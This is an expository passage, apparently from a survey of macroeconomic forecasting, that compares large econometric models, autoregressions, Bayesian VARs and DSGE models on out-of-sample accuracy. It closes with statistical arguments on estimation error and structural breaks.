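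No model was best overall. The autoregressions gave the best forecasts for about 30 per cent of the expenditure side of the national accounts, about 90 per cent of the income side, and nearly all the price indexes and financial variables. For total consumer spending in constant prices, the best econometric model's RMSE was about 1.2 times the autoregression's, and the worst model's was 3.4 times the autoregression's. For personal income, even the best econometric model's RMSE was 2.3 times the autoregression's. But a model by Gary Fromm predicted business spending on plant and equipment with an RMSE about 30 per cent below the autoregression's. The Wharton School's model was best on imports, exports and inventories, and Fromm's was best on real gross national product (GNP).

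These results are more damaging than Christ's because they cover twenty quarters instead of one year, and because the models had information about each quarter that the autoregressions lacked. They also suggest that the models failed partly because their equations were unstable. Cooper tested whether the relations fitted to 1949–60 still held in 1961–65, and in four of the seven models every consumption equation had changed significantly. The price equations held up better, and all seven in the Wharton model passed, but the autoregressions still forecast almost every price index best.

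Charles Nelson's 1972 article *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* compared one-quarter forecasts from the large model that the Federal Reserve had developed with two universities with those of simple time-series equations, which use only the past values and past errors of the variable they predict. The large model better fitted the years used to estimate it, but the simple equations were more accurate for most of the 14 variables in the quarters that followed, in the late 1960s.

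To test whether the best forecast would combine the two, Nelson then regressed actual outcomes on both sets of forecasts. If the large model had already used all the useful information in a variable's own history, the simple equation's forecast would have received a weight near zero. It often received substantial weight, so the large model was missing information in the variable's past values. This result is more informative than a comparison of accuracy, because the less accurate forecast can still contain useful information that the other lacks.

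### Forecasters who adjust their models

Klein's complaint about mechanical forecasting raised a problem for all of these contests, because the firms and universities that sold forecasts used judgment as well as equations. Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues (1972), in *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models*, described three ways they did this. They had to guess the future values of exogenous variables such as government spending. They shifted the constants in individual equations to allow for a strike, a change in behaviour, revised data or a run of errors in the same direction. If the forecast then looked unreasonable, they changed some of these decisions.

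The two-equation economy shows how much a shifted constant can matter. Its household equation is C = 20 + 0.6Y. Suppose that for several quarters consumption has been 10 higher than this equation predicts. A forecaster who expects the gap to last raises the constant from 20 to 30. With investment at 100, the income forecast rises from 300 to 325, because the multiplier of 2.5 also applies to the adjustment. If the gap lasts, the forecast will be much better, but the improvement comes from the recent errors and the forecaster's decision to carry them forward, since the 0.6 is unchanged.

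Evans and his co-authors thought that forecasts made by econometricians could bear little resemblance to forecasts made by econometric models. They called a model that nobody had ever adjusted a "straw man". Evans had made his first forecasts in 1963 without adjusting any constants, which he and his co-authors attributed to "a certain naivete". Cooper knew this argument but thought his own test was still meaningful. Adjustment requires a human forecaster, so he left it out to hold judgment constant and find out which equations were best before anybody adjusted them.

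Both positions are reasonable. Cooper's contest tests the equations alone, whereas a contest between published forecasts also tests the skill of the people using them.

The two are also hard to separate afterwards. Rerunning an old forecast with the correct exogenous values does not reliably separate them, because the forecaster chose the adjustments to go with the values he expected and might have adjusted differently if he had expected others. In late 1967, many forecasters assumed that a 10 per cent income tax surcharge would apply throughout 1968, but it took effect only in July. Replacing the assumed tax with the actual one would not recover the forecast they would have published had they known of the delay. Rerunning a forecast also required records of every adjustment. Evans and colleagues found only two groups, the Wharton School and the Office of Business Economics (a government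 agency), that had been forecasting for long enough, had kept these records and would share them.

Published forecasts have a better record than unadjusted models. Victor Zarnowitz followed the forecasts of American business and government economists for several decades, at first mostly leaving out those made with econometric models. In his later reviews, he found that forecasts of growth and inflation for the year ahead had usually been more accurate than simple extrapolations, although forecasters tended to miss the start of recessions. This doesn't contradict Cooper or Nelson, who had tested unadjusted models.

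### Sims and the vector autoregression

By the end of the 1970s, the large models forecast respectably when experts ran them, but their equations alone had difficulty outperforming autoregressions. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), Sims challenged the assumptions that made these models structural. Their builders had identified each equation by leaving out variables that appeared elsewhere in the model, just as rain is left out of Koopmans's demand equation. Sims argued that economists had chosen the many exclusions a large model needs one equation at a time, often for convenience, and that nobody would believe them all taken together. He called the resulting claims of identification "incredible".

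Expectations made the problem worse. Sims gave the example of weather in Brazil, which an economist could use to tell the supply of coffee from American demand if it affected only supply. But Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may buy extra coffee before the price goes up, so the weather belongs in the demand equation too. Anything that helps people predict the future may affect what they do now, so economists can almost never safely leave a variable out of an equation. Lucas had used expectations to argue that fitted relations would shift under a new policy, while Sims used them to argue that economists had not identified the relations in the first place.

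Sims accepted that the large models could still be useful for forecasting, which does not require identification. But if their exclusion restrictions were not credible, forecasters could drop them and use a vector autoregression (VAR). His own VAR had six variables (money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices), and he estimated it separately for the United States and West Germany.

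Without the exclusions, a model has many more coefficients to estimate. With six variables and four past quarters of each, every equation has 24 lagged terms and a constant, which makes 150 coefficients in total. A seventh variable raises the total to 203. Twenty-five years of quarterly data provide only 100 observations for each equation, and many of the lagged variables move closely together. Regression chooses the coefficients that make past errors as small as possible, so with this many coefficients it will also fit accidents that won't happen again, which is called overfitting. The equations then describe the past very well, but their forecasts can be erratic.

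The exclusions in the large models had limited this problem, whether or not they were true, because a coefficient set to zero does not have to be estimated. Sims had given a good reason not to believe the exclusions, but a forecaster who dropped them needed another way to limit estimation error.

### Litterman's prior and its record

Robert Litterman developed such a method with Sims and others at the University of Minnesota and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. He gave each coefficient a prior, which consists of a starting value and a measure of how far the coefficient might plausibly lie from it. The data could then move the coefficient, but only as far as the strength of the evidence justified, whereas an exclusion fixes it at zero and an unrestricted VAR lets it take any value.

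The starting values treat each variable as a random walk, meaning that its best forecast is its latest value, perhaps plus a constant average change. In the equation for unemployment, the coefficient on last quarter's unemployment starts at 1 and every other coefficient starts at 0. Coefficients on older quarters are held closer to zero because recent values usually matter more, and coefficients on other variables are held closer to zero than those on the variable's own past values.

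The estimate is then an average of the starting value and the regression's value, weighted toward the more precise of the two. (This treats each coefficient separately, whereas the full method estimates all the coefficients in an equation together.) Suppose ordinary regression puts the coefficient on last quarter's unemployment at 0.6, with a standard error of 0.2, and the prior is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two are equally precise, so the estimate is 0.8. For the money supply three quarters ago, suppose the regression coefficient is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.15, and the prior is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error or deviation, so the prior counts nine times as much as the data and the estimate is 0.03. The money supply would therefore have little influence on the forecast unless the evidence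 for it were much stronger.

Litterman had in effect built Friedman's zero point, the naive forecast, into the model. With a very tight prior, the VAR gives the naive forecast for every variable, and with a very loose one it is Sims's unrestricted system. Litterman chose a setting between the two by checking which gave good out-of-sample forecasts. The prior is based on the experience that no-change forecasts are hard to beat, not on a theory of households or firms. Litterman used the data to find where those forecasts could be improved.

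Litterman began issuing regular forecasts from a small Bayesian vector autoregression in 1980. In *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions: Five Years of Experience* (1986), he reported that they had been about as accurate, on average, as those of the best-known commercial services. The model forecast real growth and unemployment well but inflation poorly. It cost very little to run, and anybody with the same data could reproduce its forecasts.

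Litterman's record is better evidence than a comparison run afterward, because he made his forecasts before the outcomes were known, with the data available at the time. The commercial forecasters he competed against usually started work in the middle of a quarter, when monthly figures on employment and prices had already come in, and could adjust any forecast that looked wrong. Litterman matched them on average without adjusting his model's forecasts by hand. But five years is a short period, and this one was dominated by two recessions and a steep fall in inflation. Forecasts made a quarter apart for the same year also tend to have similar errors. The record therefore supports rough equality with the commercial services but not a finer ranking.

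### The limits of a forecast contest

A forecast contest can show whether a method adds anything to a benchmark for particular variables, horizons and years. Cooper's results are for forecasts one quarter ahead, when a variable's own recent values often predict it very well. The reversal at eight quarters in Stock and Watson's unemployment forecasts suggests that Cooper's results may not hold at longer horizons.

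In conditional contests, a model that explains less can score better. Evans and his co-authors gave the extreme example of a "model" in which GNP equals a price index multiplied by a quantity index, both exogenous. It predicts perfectly when given the actual values of the indexes, but it is useless to a forecaster who has to guess them. Cooper reduced this problem by marking the models that received extra price indexes, but marking cannot remove it entirely while models differ in what they explain. Unconditional contests avoid this problem, but they can count a useful forecast as a miss. For example, a government may respond to a forecast of recession by cutting taxes and so prevent the recession.

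None of the contests of this period tested a prediction about a change of policy, the use Christ had claimed for his model. Cooper's results on taxes and transfers come closest. Nearly all of the equations for these items shifted between 1949–60 and 1961–65, which did not surprise him, since the rates had changed at least three times over the whole period. The autoregressions forecast most of the items better than the models did. But a forecaster using one of the models in practice would have looked up the new tax rates and rewritten the equations, as with the 25 per cent tax in the two-equation economy. Cooper's mechanical procedure did not allow for that, so his results show how badly an equation forecasts with the old rates, but not how well it would have done with the new ones.

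## Forecast tests of DSGE models against vector autoregressions

While Litterman was publishing forecasts from a model with almost no economic theory, other economists followed Lucas's advice and built models from the decisions of households and firms. These early DSGE models let economists run policy experiments that avoided the Lucas critique, but *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) reports that economists thought them too simple for practical forecasting. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters changed that view with *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), which estimated a much larger model on American data and found that it could compete with Bayesian VARs in forecasting quarters outside the estimation sample. Many central banks then built their own DSGE models and began forecasting with them.

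These models also removed a problem that had undermined the forecast comparisons of the 1970s, the need to supply future values of exogenous variables. A DSGE model treats even government spending as a random process and forecasts it along with everything else, so economists could compare its unconditional forecasts with a VAR's on nearly equal terms.

### The Smets–Wouters model

The model contains households, firms and a central bank. Households decide how much to consume, work and invest, looking ahead indefinitely. They judge their consumption against a standard that moves slowly with past consumption, so their spending responds gradually to news. They also own the economy's capital and rent it to firms. Changing the pace of investment is costly, and so is using existing capital more intensively.

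Each firm sells a slightly different product and can set its own price, but only a random share of firms can reconsider their prices in any quarter. The rest raise their prices partly in line with past inflation. If 25% of firms could reconsider each quarter, a firm would do so once a year on average, so it would have to consider its costs well beyond the current quarter when setting a price. Wages work in the same way, and the central bank sets its interest rate by a rule that responds to inflation and output.

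The model includes seven kinds of random shock, among them shocks to productivity, government purchases and monetary policy. It also uses seven data series: output, consumption, investment, hours worked, real wages, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Smets and Wouters needed many of the costs and delays to reproduce how slowly these series move, so the model's structure comes partly from theory and partly from knowledge of the data it is supposed to explain.

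### From decisions to a forecast

Expectations make such a model harder to solve than the two-equation economy, because today's inflation depends on what people expect inflation to be tomorrow. DSGE modellers usually assume rational expectations, which means that people in the model forecast as well as the model itself can. A very small example shows how this works. Call the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level the gap, and suppose that

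inflation now = 0.9 × inflation expected next quarter + 0.11 × gap now + a random surprise

gap next quarter = 0.5 × gap now + a random surprise.

If the gap is 1 now, people expect it to be 0.5 next quarter, 0.25 the quarter after and so on. Adding up the effects of the current and expected gaps, discounted by 0.9 per quarter, gives 0.11 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.2. Inflation is therefore 0.2 times the gap, plus the inflation surprise. This equation no longer contains expectations, and next quarter's forecast is 0.5 for the gap and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for inflation.

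The solution has the form of a VAR with one lag. An ordinary VAR would estimate four coefficients, the effects of last quarter's gap and inflation on each variable. In the solved model, last quarter's inflation has a coefficient of zero in both equations, and the other two coefficients are linked. If the gap's persistence rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and firms' pricing stayed the same, the inflation coefficient would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.31. Economists call such a link a cross-equation restriction. It also addresses Lucas's critique, because when a policy change alters the gap's persistence, economists can calculate how the forecasting equation for inflation changes.

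The same holds for a full DSGE model after linearisation, which replaces its curved equations with straight-line approximations near the economy's normal state. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) adds that the model must satisfy a technical condition that lets an economist recover its shocks from the observed data, and that a VAR with only a few lags may approximate it poorly.

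To estimate the model, economists use the Kalman filter to infer unobserved variables, such as productivity, from the seven observed series. They can then calculate how probable the historical data would be for any values of the parameters. Like Litterman, they combine this probability with a prior, but theirs applies to quantities such as how often firms reset prices. Edge and Gürkaynak estimated 36 parameters this way, 17 of them describing the shocks, and fixed five others in advance. An unrestricted VAR with the same seven variables and four lags has 203 coefficients.

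A DSGE model's forecast comes from running its solved equations forward from the latest estimate of the economy's state. In *Evaluating point and density forecasts of DSGE models*, Wolters (2013) did this 10,000 times for each forecast date, drawing new parameter values and future shocks each time, and averaged the results.

Testing a DSGE model against a Bayesian VAR compares two ways of restricting the same kind of equations. In the Bayesian VAR, Litterman's prior pulls the forecast of each variable towards a naive one. The DSGE model instead forces the coefficients into a pattern consistent with its account of households and firms. If that account is roughly right, the DSGE model should benefit from having so few parameters to estimate, but if it is wrong, no amount of data can correct the pattern.

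### Theory against statistics with the same information

Smets and Wouters used a Bayesian VAR as the benchmark for their own test, which covered 1990 to 2004. Wolters ran a broader comparison of four DSGE models at 123 forecast dates between 1984 and 2000. At each date he gave the models only the data that the Federal Reserve's staff had when they prepared the Greenbook, their confidential forecast for the Fed's policy committee. He also built Bayesian VARs with the same three, seven or eleven variables as the DSGE models.

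The table gives some of his results for forecasts three quarters beyond the current one. Each number is an RMSE divided by the Greenbook's.

| Model | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Small New Keynesian DSGE model (3 variables) | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Fuhrer–Moore model (3 variables) | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Bayesian VAR (3 variables) | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Smets–Wouters model (7 variables) | 0.86 | 1.17 |
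| Bayesian VAR (7 variables) | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Federal Reserve's DSGE model (11 variables) | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| Bayesian VAR (11 variables) | 0.94 | 1.30 |

The Smets–Wouters model beat the VAR of its own size on both growth and inflation. The Fed's DSGE model tied with its VAR on growth and lost on inflation, while one of the two small structural models did better than its VAR and the other did worse. Wolters concluded that economic structure did not systematically help or hurt accuracy. The exception was interest rates, which the VARs forecast much better over the first few quarters. He thought the policy rules in the DSGE models might be too simple, since each uses only a few variables to explain what the Federal Reserve does.

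Comparing DSGE models with vector autoregressions gives better evidence on structure than comparing them with the Greenbook, because the Fed's staff, like the commercial forecasters Litterman competed against, had monthly figures that the models lacked. When Wolters added the Greenbook's estimate of the current quarter to the Smets–Wouters model's data, the model's error on next quarter's inflation fell from 1.42 times the Greenbook's to 1.12 times, so most of the staff's advantage at that horizon came from knowing the current state of the economy.

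The choice of DSGE model also mattered. None of the four was best throughout the period, and a simple average of their forecasts was often more accurate than any single model. A central bank choosing a model in 1984 could not have picked the Smets–Wouters model, which later forecast growth most accurately, because it did not yet exist.

### How much the benchmark matters

Gürkaynak and colleagues suspected that the Smets–Wouters DSGE model owed its reputation to comparisons with a weak benchmark. Using real-time data, they forecast 1992 to 2007 with the model and several statistical alternatives. Four quarters ahead, the RMSE of the customary seven-variable Bayesian VAR was 1.31 times the DSGE model's for output growth and 1.80 times for inflation. An unrestricted three-variable VAR lowered the inflation ratio to 1.09, and the simplest method, a separate autoregression for each variable,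 did better still.

The Bayesian VAR's prior is a likely reason for its failure. Following Smets and Wouters, Gürkaynak and colleagues pulled each series towards a random walk, so the prior for next quarter's growth rate was this quarter's. That suits the level of output, but an unusually good quarter for growth is a poor guide to the next one. Wolters had instead pulled growth towards its average, and his seven-variable VAR came much closer to the Smets–Wouters model's accuracy, with errors 1.13 times as large for growth and 1.21 times for inflation at the comparable horizon. The periods differ, so the prior may not explain the whole difference.

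The autoregression was harder for the DSGE model to beat. Gürkaynak and colleagues summarise that the autoregression is typically better on output growth at short horizons and the DSGE model at long ones, while the reverse holds for inflation. Their detailed results show that this summary is fragile. They estimated the models on both a rolling window of the latest 20 years and a recursive window that keeps all the earlier data. The numbers below are the autoregression's RMSE divided by the DSGE model's, so a number above 1 means the DSGE model was more accurate.

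| Variable and estimation window | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, rolling | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Output growth, recursive | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Inflation, rolling | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Inflation, recursive | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.55 |

For output growth, the rolling and recursive windows give similar results, although the differences in the rolling results are too small to rule out chance. For inflation, the autoregression is more accurate at longer horizons with the rolling window, but the DSGE model is more accurate at every horizon with the recursive one. Gürkaynak and colleagues call the results of the two windows qualitatively similar, which is true only of growth.

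The high inflation of the 1970s probably explains the reversal. At long horizons, an autoregression's forecasts drift back towards the average of its estimation sample. The recursive window keeps the 1970s in that sample, while the rolling window gradually drops them. Which method forecast inflation better therefore depended on how quickly the forecaster discarded old data, a choice unrelated to economic theory.

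The comparison also changed over time, with the DSGE model's inflation forecasts deteriorating against the statistical ones towards the end of the period. Gürkaynak and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to other models. Smets and Wouters had designed their model to fit data up to about 2004, so the hindsight that Christ warned about affects tests on earlier years, even when the researcher uses only the figures available at the time. A test free of this hindsight can use only data from after the model was finished, and for this model the financial crisis began soon afterwards.

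### Good by comparison, poor in absolute terms

Edge and Gürkaynak wanted to learn how much weight central bankers should give to the DSGE model alongside other forecasts. They re-estimated the Smets–Wouters model on real-time data for each Greenbook from 1992 to 2004 and found, as others had, that it usually had a lower RMSE than both the Greenbook and the Bayesian VAR. The Greenbook had a lower RMSE than the DSGE model only for inflation at very short horizons.

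They then asked whether the forecasts were any good. One way to find out is to fit a line to the outcomes and the forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast.

A good forecast gives an a of 0 and a b of 1, and it explains much of the variation in the outcome. For inflation four quarters ahead (counting the current quarter as the first), b was about 0.2 for the DSGE model, the Bayesian VAR and the Greenbook. When any of these forecasts was a point higher, actual inflation was on average only a fifth of a point higher. None explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in inflation. For output growth, b was 0.5 for the DSGE model, 0.1 for the VAR and slightly negative for the Greenbook. The DSGE model explained the most variation in output growth, at 8 per cent.

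The DSGE model's typical error on inflation six quarters ahead was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate. Edge and Gürkaynak calculated that a 95 per cent interval around such a forecast would be 3.6 points wide, so a forecast of 2 per cent would be compatible with inflation anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.8 per cent. A constant forecast equal to the period's average did about as well as all three methods and often better. Nobody in 1992 could have known that average, but the comparison shows how little information the forecasts contained about movements around it.

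American inflation and growth had been unusually steady since the mid-1980s, a period economists call the Great Moderation. Earlier research had found the Greenbook's inflation forecasts excellent, but that research covered years when inflation rose and fell by large amounts, so there was more to predict. From 1992 inflation mostly fluctuated at random around a stable level.

A DSGE model can itself imply that this will happen. In the small example, suppose the central bank becomes so effective that it removes any gap within a quarter, and the 0.5 falls to zero. The expected gap next quarter is then always zero, and so is the expected deviation of inflation. Firms still set prices as before, and the 0.11 is unchanged. The model's structure is still exactly right, but it can no longer forecast either variable better than a constant.

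Edge and Gürkaynak therefore argued that poor forecasts for the years after 1992 could even count in the DSGE model's favour. Their own model complicates the argument, because its central bank cannot stabilise prices, wages and output simultaneously, so some movements should remain predictable. They left calculating how much to later work. They also pointed out that a model with no economics, in which inflation is a constant plus random noise, implies the same lack of predictability. Forecasts for those years therefore could not distinguish a good structural model from a bad one, and similar accuracy across methods in that period is weak evidence of how they would compare when inflation changes a lot.

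This also limits Friedman's objection to Christ, because in a well-stabilised economy even a correct model would do no better than a naive forecast.

### Theory as a prior

In 2004, Del Negro and Schorfheide proposed the DSGE-VAR, a hybrid of theory and statistics. It replaces Litterman's random-walk prior with one centered on the coefficients that a DSGE model implies. In effect, the forecaster simulates artificial data from the DSGE model and adds them to the real data before estimating a VAR. A weight λ sets the ratio of artificial to real data, so with 100 real quarters and λ equal to 2, the artificial sample is 200 quarters long. A very small λ gives an almost unrestricted VAR, and an infinite λ fully imposes the DSGE model's restrictions.

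The data can help to choose λ. Economists have often found that as λ increases, a measure of fit that penalises needless flexibility rises and then falls, so the best setting is between pure statistics and pure theory. In the European Central Bank's model of the euro area, the best values ranged from 2.5 to 6, depending on the number of lags in the VAR, according to Christoffel's (2012) slides for a conference discussion. A peak in the middle suggests that the theory's restrictions are useful but partly false.

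In *Putting the New Keynesian DSGE model to the real-time forecasting test*, the paper Christoffel was discussing, Kolasa, Rubaszek and Skrzypczyński reached a different result for the United States. They compared a DSGE model with DSGE-VARs, Bayesian VARs and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a survey of business economists, from 1994 to 2008. The DSGE model's errors were at least as low as those of the DSGE-VARs for most variables and horizons. Once they gave it the professionals' estimate of the current quarter, it was also at least as accurate as the professionals for every variable and horizon. But its absolute accuracy was poor, and its probabilities for different outcomes were unreliable.

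Christoffel noted that most studies find the hybrid more accurate, and suggested a reason this one did not. The weight λ was chosen by how well the hybrid fitted all the series jointly in the estimation sample, but the forecasts were scored separately for each variable in later quarters, and the best λ for one purpose need not be best for the other. Kolasa and colleagues also left wages out of the data, which makes their results harder to compare with other tests of the Smets–Wouters model. On balance, a hybrid seems a sensible default, but it doesn't reliably forecast better than the DSGE model it is built on.

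### The 2008 recession

Edge and Gürkaynak looked separately at forecasts for three quarters during the financial crisis: the end of 2007, when the recession began; the autumn of 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed; and the start of 2009. A year ahead, the DSGE model's forecasts were close to the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of about 50 private forecasters. All the forecasts missed the recession and then its severity. The Blue Chip forecasts improved as each quarter approached because the forecasters could follow monthly figures and policy news. The DSGE model and the Bayesian VAR had no such information, and both predicted deeply negative interest rates because neither model prevented rates from falling below zero.

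The Smets–Wouters model had no banks or housing market, though economists knew how to add them before 2008. In *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014) tested whether adding them would have improved forecasts. They built two extensions of a benchmark close to the Smets–Wouters model. In one, firms borrow from banks that charge more when lending is riskier. In the other, households borrow against their houses, and the model uses four more data series: house prices, home building, mortgage lending and mortgage rates. They forecast each quarter from 1990 to 2010 and scored the years before the crisis separately.

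In the calm years neither extension consistently improved the forecasts, and both made the uncertainty ranges less accurate. In the crisis all three models failed to predict how far activity would fall. The housing model's average error on output and other real variables was about half that of the other two, but this result rests on 13 forecasts of a single episode, which began in the housing market. Before 2007, a forecaster comparing past accuracy would have had little reason to choose the housing model.

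The benchmark model forces output, consumption and investment to share a common trend, but before the crisis consumption's share of American output was rising and investment's was falling. The model therefore predicted too little consumption and too much investment. It also predicted too much inflation, probably because prices rose by an average of 1.36 per cent a quarter from 1970 to 1989 and by only 0.58 per cent afterwards. A forecaster could remove the errors on consumption and investment by dropping the common-trend restriction, but that would also drop part of the theory.

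*DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2012) made the strongest case for such models as forecasting tools. Kolasa and Rubaszek report that Del Negro and Schorfheide's version of the Smets–Wouters model with financial frictions was better at forecasting the Great Recession, especially when it was given current interest rates and credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. Spreads react within days, whereas the national accounts appear weeks after a quarter ends, so some of the improvement came from timely information, as it had when Wolters gave his models the Fed's estimate of the current quarter.

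### Forecasts made before the event

The forecasts in all these tests were made after the fact. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has a better kind of record, because it used its DSGE model, which includes financial intermediaries, to forecast in real time from March 2010 onwards. Its economists produced forecasts about eight times a year, roughly two weeks before each meeting of the Fed's policy committee, and at first circulated them only in internal documents, according to a New York Fed post that beSpacific republished.

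In *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery*, Cai, Del Negro and colleagues (2018) evaluated the New York Fed's DSGE forecasts for the years after the Great Recession. The forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters. For output growth, they were clearly more accurate than the median projection of the Federal Open Market Committee, whose members had kept expecting a quicker recovery. Cai and colleagues credit the model's financial frictions, which imply that an economy recovers slowly from a financial crisis. This is the best evidence that structure can improve a forecast, because the bank's economists made the forecasts before the outcomes were known and could explain why the model was right, although it covers only one slow recovery in one country.

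The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was a harder test for central banks, and the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened markedly, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had made similar errors. He was more critical of the Bank's main DSGE model, COMPASS, which had serious shortcomings. Staff had worked around them with makeshift adjustments and judgment, which made the published forecast hard to trace to any model. Attempts to score the commercial forecasters of the 1960s had failed for the same reason.

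Bernanke recommended that the Bank overhaul its models and software, stop relying on its fan charts of uncertainty, and publish alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. The Bank committed to act on all of his recommendations and began to publish scenarios. It kept its structural models because a scenario in which energy prices rise again and workers demand compensation, for example, requires some account of how wages respond to prices. His review is therefore more relevant to how a central bank uses a structural model than to whether a VAR would have forecast better.

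### Machine learning and pretrained models

Machine-learning methods are the newest statistical alternatives to DSGE models. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each splitting past quarters into groups by rules such as "unemployment rose and oil prices fell". It can use a hundred data series and, unlike a linear VAR, detect effects that appear only in some conditions. But like Sims's unrestricted VAR, it tends to overfit when trained on few quarters of data.

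A pretrained time-series model addresses the shortage of data differently. Its developers train a neural network on a very large collection of series, such as retail sales, traffic and electricity demand, and a forecaster can then apply it to inflation without estimating anything. The training serves the same purpose as Litterman's prior by supplying expectations, learned from other series, about how series usually behave.

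These models are unusually difficult to test on past data. If the training collection included American inflation up to 2023, or other series that moved with it, the model's forecasts for 2021 can draw on data that forecasters lacked at the time. The objection Gürkaynak and colleagues raised against the Smets–Wouters model applies more strongly here, because a network can store past values as well as reflect its builders' hindsight. Only forecasts of quarters after the training data end are a clean test, and there are still few of those because developers released the first widely used models of this kind in 2023 and 2024. A high score on the 1990s or 2010s is weak evidence that such a model would have beaten a VAR at the time.

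### How much of the old verdict survives

Cooper and Nelson had good evidence that autoregressions beat the equations of the large models of their day, but autoregressions do not beat DSGE models as a general rule. Wolters' comparison is the most direct test, because it paired each structural model with a VAR that used the same variables and data, and neither kind of model was systematically better. A simple autoregression is still hard to beat. Of Wolters' four structural models, only Smets–Wouters forecast output growth more accurately than an autoregression, and only from three quarters ahead.

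The DSGE models' better forecasts may be due less to their economic theory than to their small number of parameters. An unrestricted VAR has far more to estimate, and Bayesian VARs gained a similar advantage from priors that contain no theory of households. A firmer conclusion is difficult because few of the tests are independent. Most use American data from the same two calm decades, and several test the same model.

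A DSGE model that forecasts only as well as a vector autoregression is still useful to a central bank, because the bank's staff have to explain their forecasts. The model gives them a consistent account of why inflation should fall and how the interest rate affects it. Edge and Gürkaynak valued the models partly for this. These tests suggest that a bank can usually get such an account without losing forecast accuracy, provided that it re-estimates the model often and starts from a good estimate of the current quarter.

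## Simulations and statistical theory on why simple models forecast well

A forecaster who knew the economy's true equations, their exact coefficients and the future value of every input would beat any naive benchmark on average. But in practice, forecasters estimate the coefficients from short records, the equations may change afterwards, and the inputs are often guesses. Any of these problems can make a true model forecast worse than a simpler, false one, regardless of the economic theory behind it.

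### Estimation error

Suppose next year's growth equals β times this year's value of one predictor, such as the interest rate, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The predictor is standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

Leaving the predictor out adds β² to a forecaster's average squared error. Including it requires estimating β, and with n observations the estimate has a variance of about 1/n, which adds about 1/n to the average squared error. Leaving the predictor out therefore gives better forecasts whenever β² is below 1/n, even though the predictor does affect growth.

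With 22 observations, the number Christ had, estimating a predictor's effect adds 1/n, or 0.045, to the squared error, and the break-even effect is about 0.21. If the true effect is 0.1, omitting the predictor adds only 0.01, so the forecaster is better off omitting it. If the true effect is 0.4, omitting it adds 0.16, and the forecaster should keep it. With 100 observations, the break-even effect falls to 0.1.

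A group of extra predictors improves forecasts one period ahead only if it reduces the squared error by more than 1/n for each coefficient, where n is the number of observations. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, showed that this rule holds approximately for the kind of data macroeconomists use. Earlier proofs needed stricter assumptions. Estimating the 24 lagged terms in each equation of Sims's VAR from 100 observations adds roughly a quarter to the variance of the forecast error, so the lagged terms have to explain at least that much before they help.

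Correlation between predictors raises the break-even effect further. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2018) considers two predictors with a correlation of ρ. When the forecaster drops one, the other captures part of its effect, so the loss is only β²(1 − ρ²). With 22 observations, a correlation of 0.9 raises the break-even effect from 0.21 to 0.49. Many macroeconomic series are this closely correlated, which is one reason large models gain so little from their extra variables.

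The two papers agree on the break-even point, where the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 1 on average, but they recommend different tests. Clark and McCracken would keep the simpler model unless the data show that the effect is above the break-even size. At the 10 per cent level, this requires a t-statistic of about 2.3 instead of the usual 1.6. Castle and colleagues favour a looser test than the conventional one, and their formulas suggest why. With 22 observations, dropping a useless predictor lowers the average squared error by 4 per cent, but dropping one whose t-statistic averages 4 raises it by 66 per cent. The stricter test suits a forecaster with many weak candidate predictors, and the looser one suits a forecaster who expects a few strong ones.

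A forecaster can also average the forecasts with and without the predictor. Clark and McCracken note that a simple average is the best forecast at the break-even point. In the example with 22 observations, it adds 0.023 to the squared error, half as much as either forecast alone. Litterman's prior is a similar compromise between using a predictor and leaving it out.

### Structural breaks

Clements and Hendry's *Forecasting with Breaks* defines a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters, and distinguishes breaks that happen before a forecast from breaks that happen after it. If growth has been 2 per cent for years and jumps to 5 per cent after the forecast, a forecast using the past average and one using the latest rate both miss by 3 points. The choice of method matters when the break has already happened.

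Suppose that growth is 2 per cent for five years and 5 per cent in the sixth. The average of the six years is 2.5 per cent. If growth has moved permanently to 5 per cent, a forecast equal to the average will be 2.5 points too low next year, while a forecast equal to the latest rate will be correct. After five years of growth at 5 per cent, the average is still only 3.5 per cent, and every forecast based on it since the change has been too low.

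If the sixth year was only noise and growth returns to 2 per cent, the latest rate does much worse:

| Forecast for next year | Miss if growth stays at 5% | Miss if growth returns to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six years (2.5%) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Latest rate (5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Halfway between 2% and 5% (3.5%) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Forecasting the latest rate gives a lower expected squared error than forecasting the average only if the chance of a lasting change is above 58 per cent. A forecaster who thinks the chance is one half should forecast 3.5 per cent. AI forecasters face the same decision whenever a capability trend seems to steepen.

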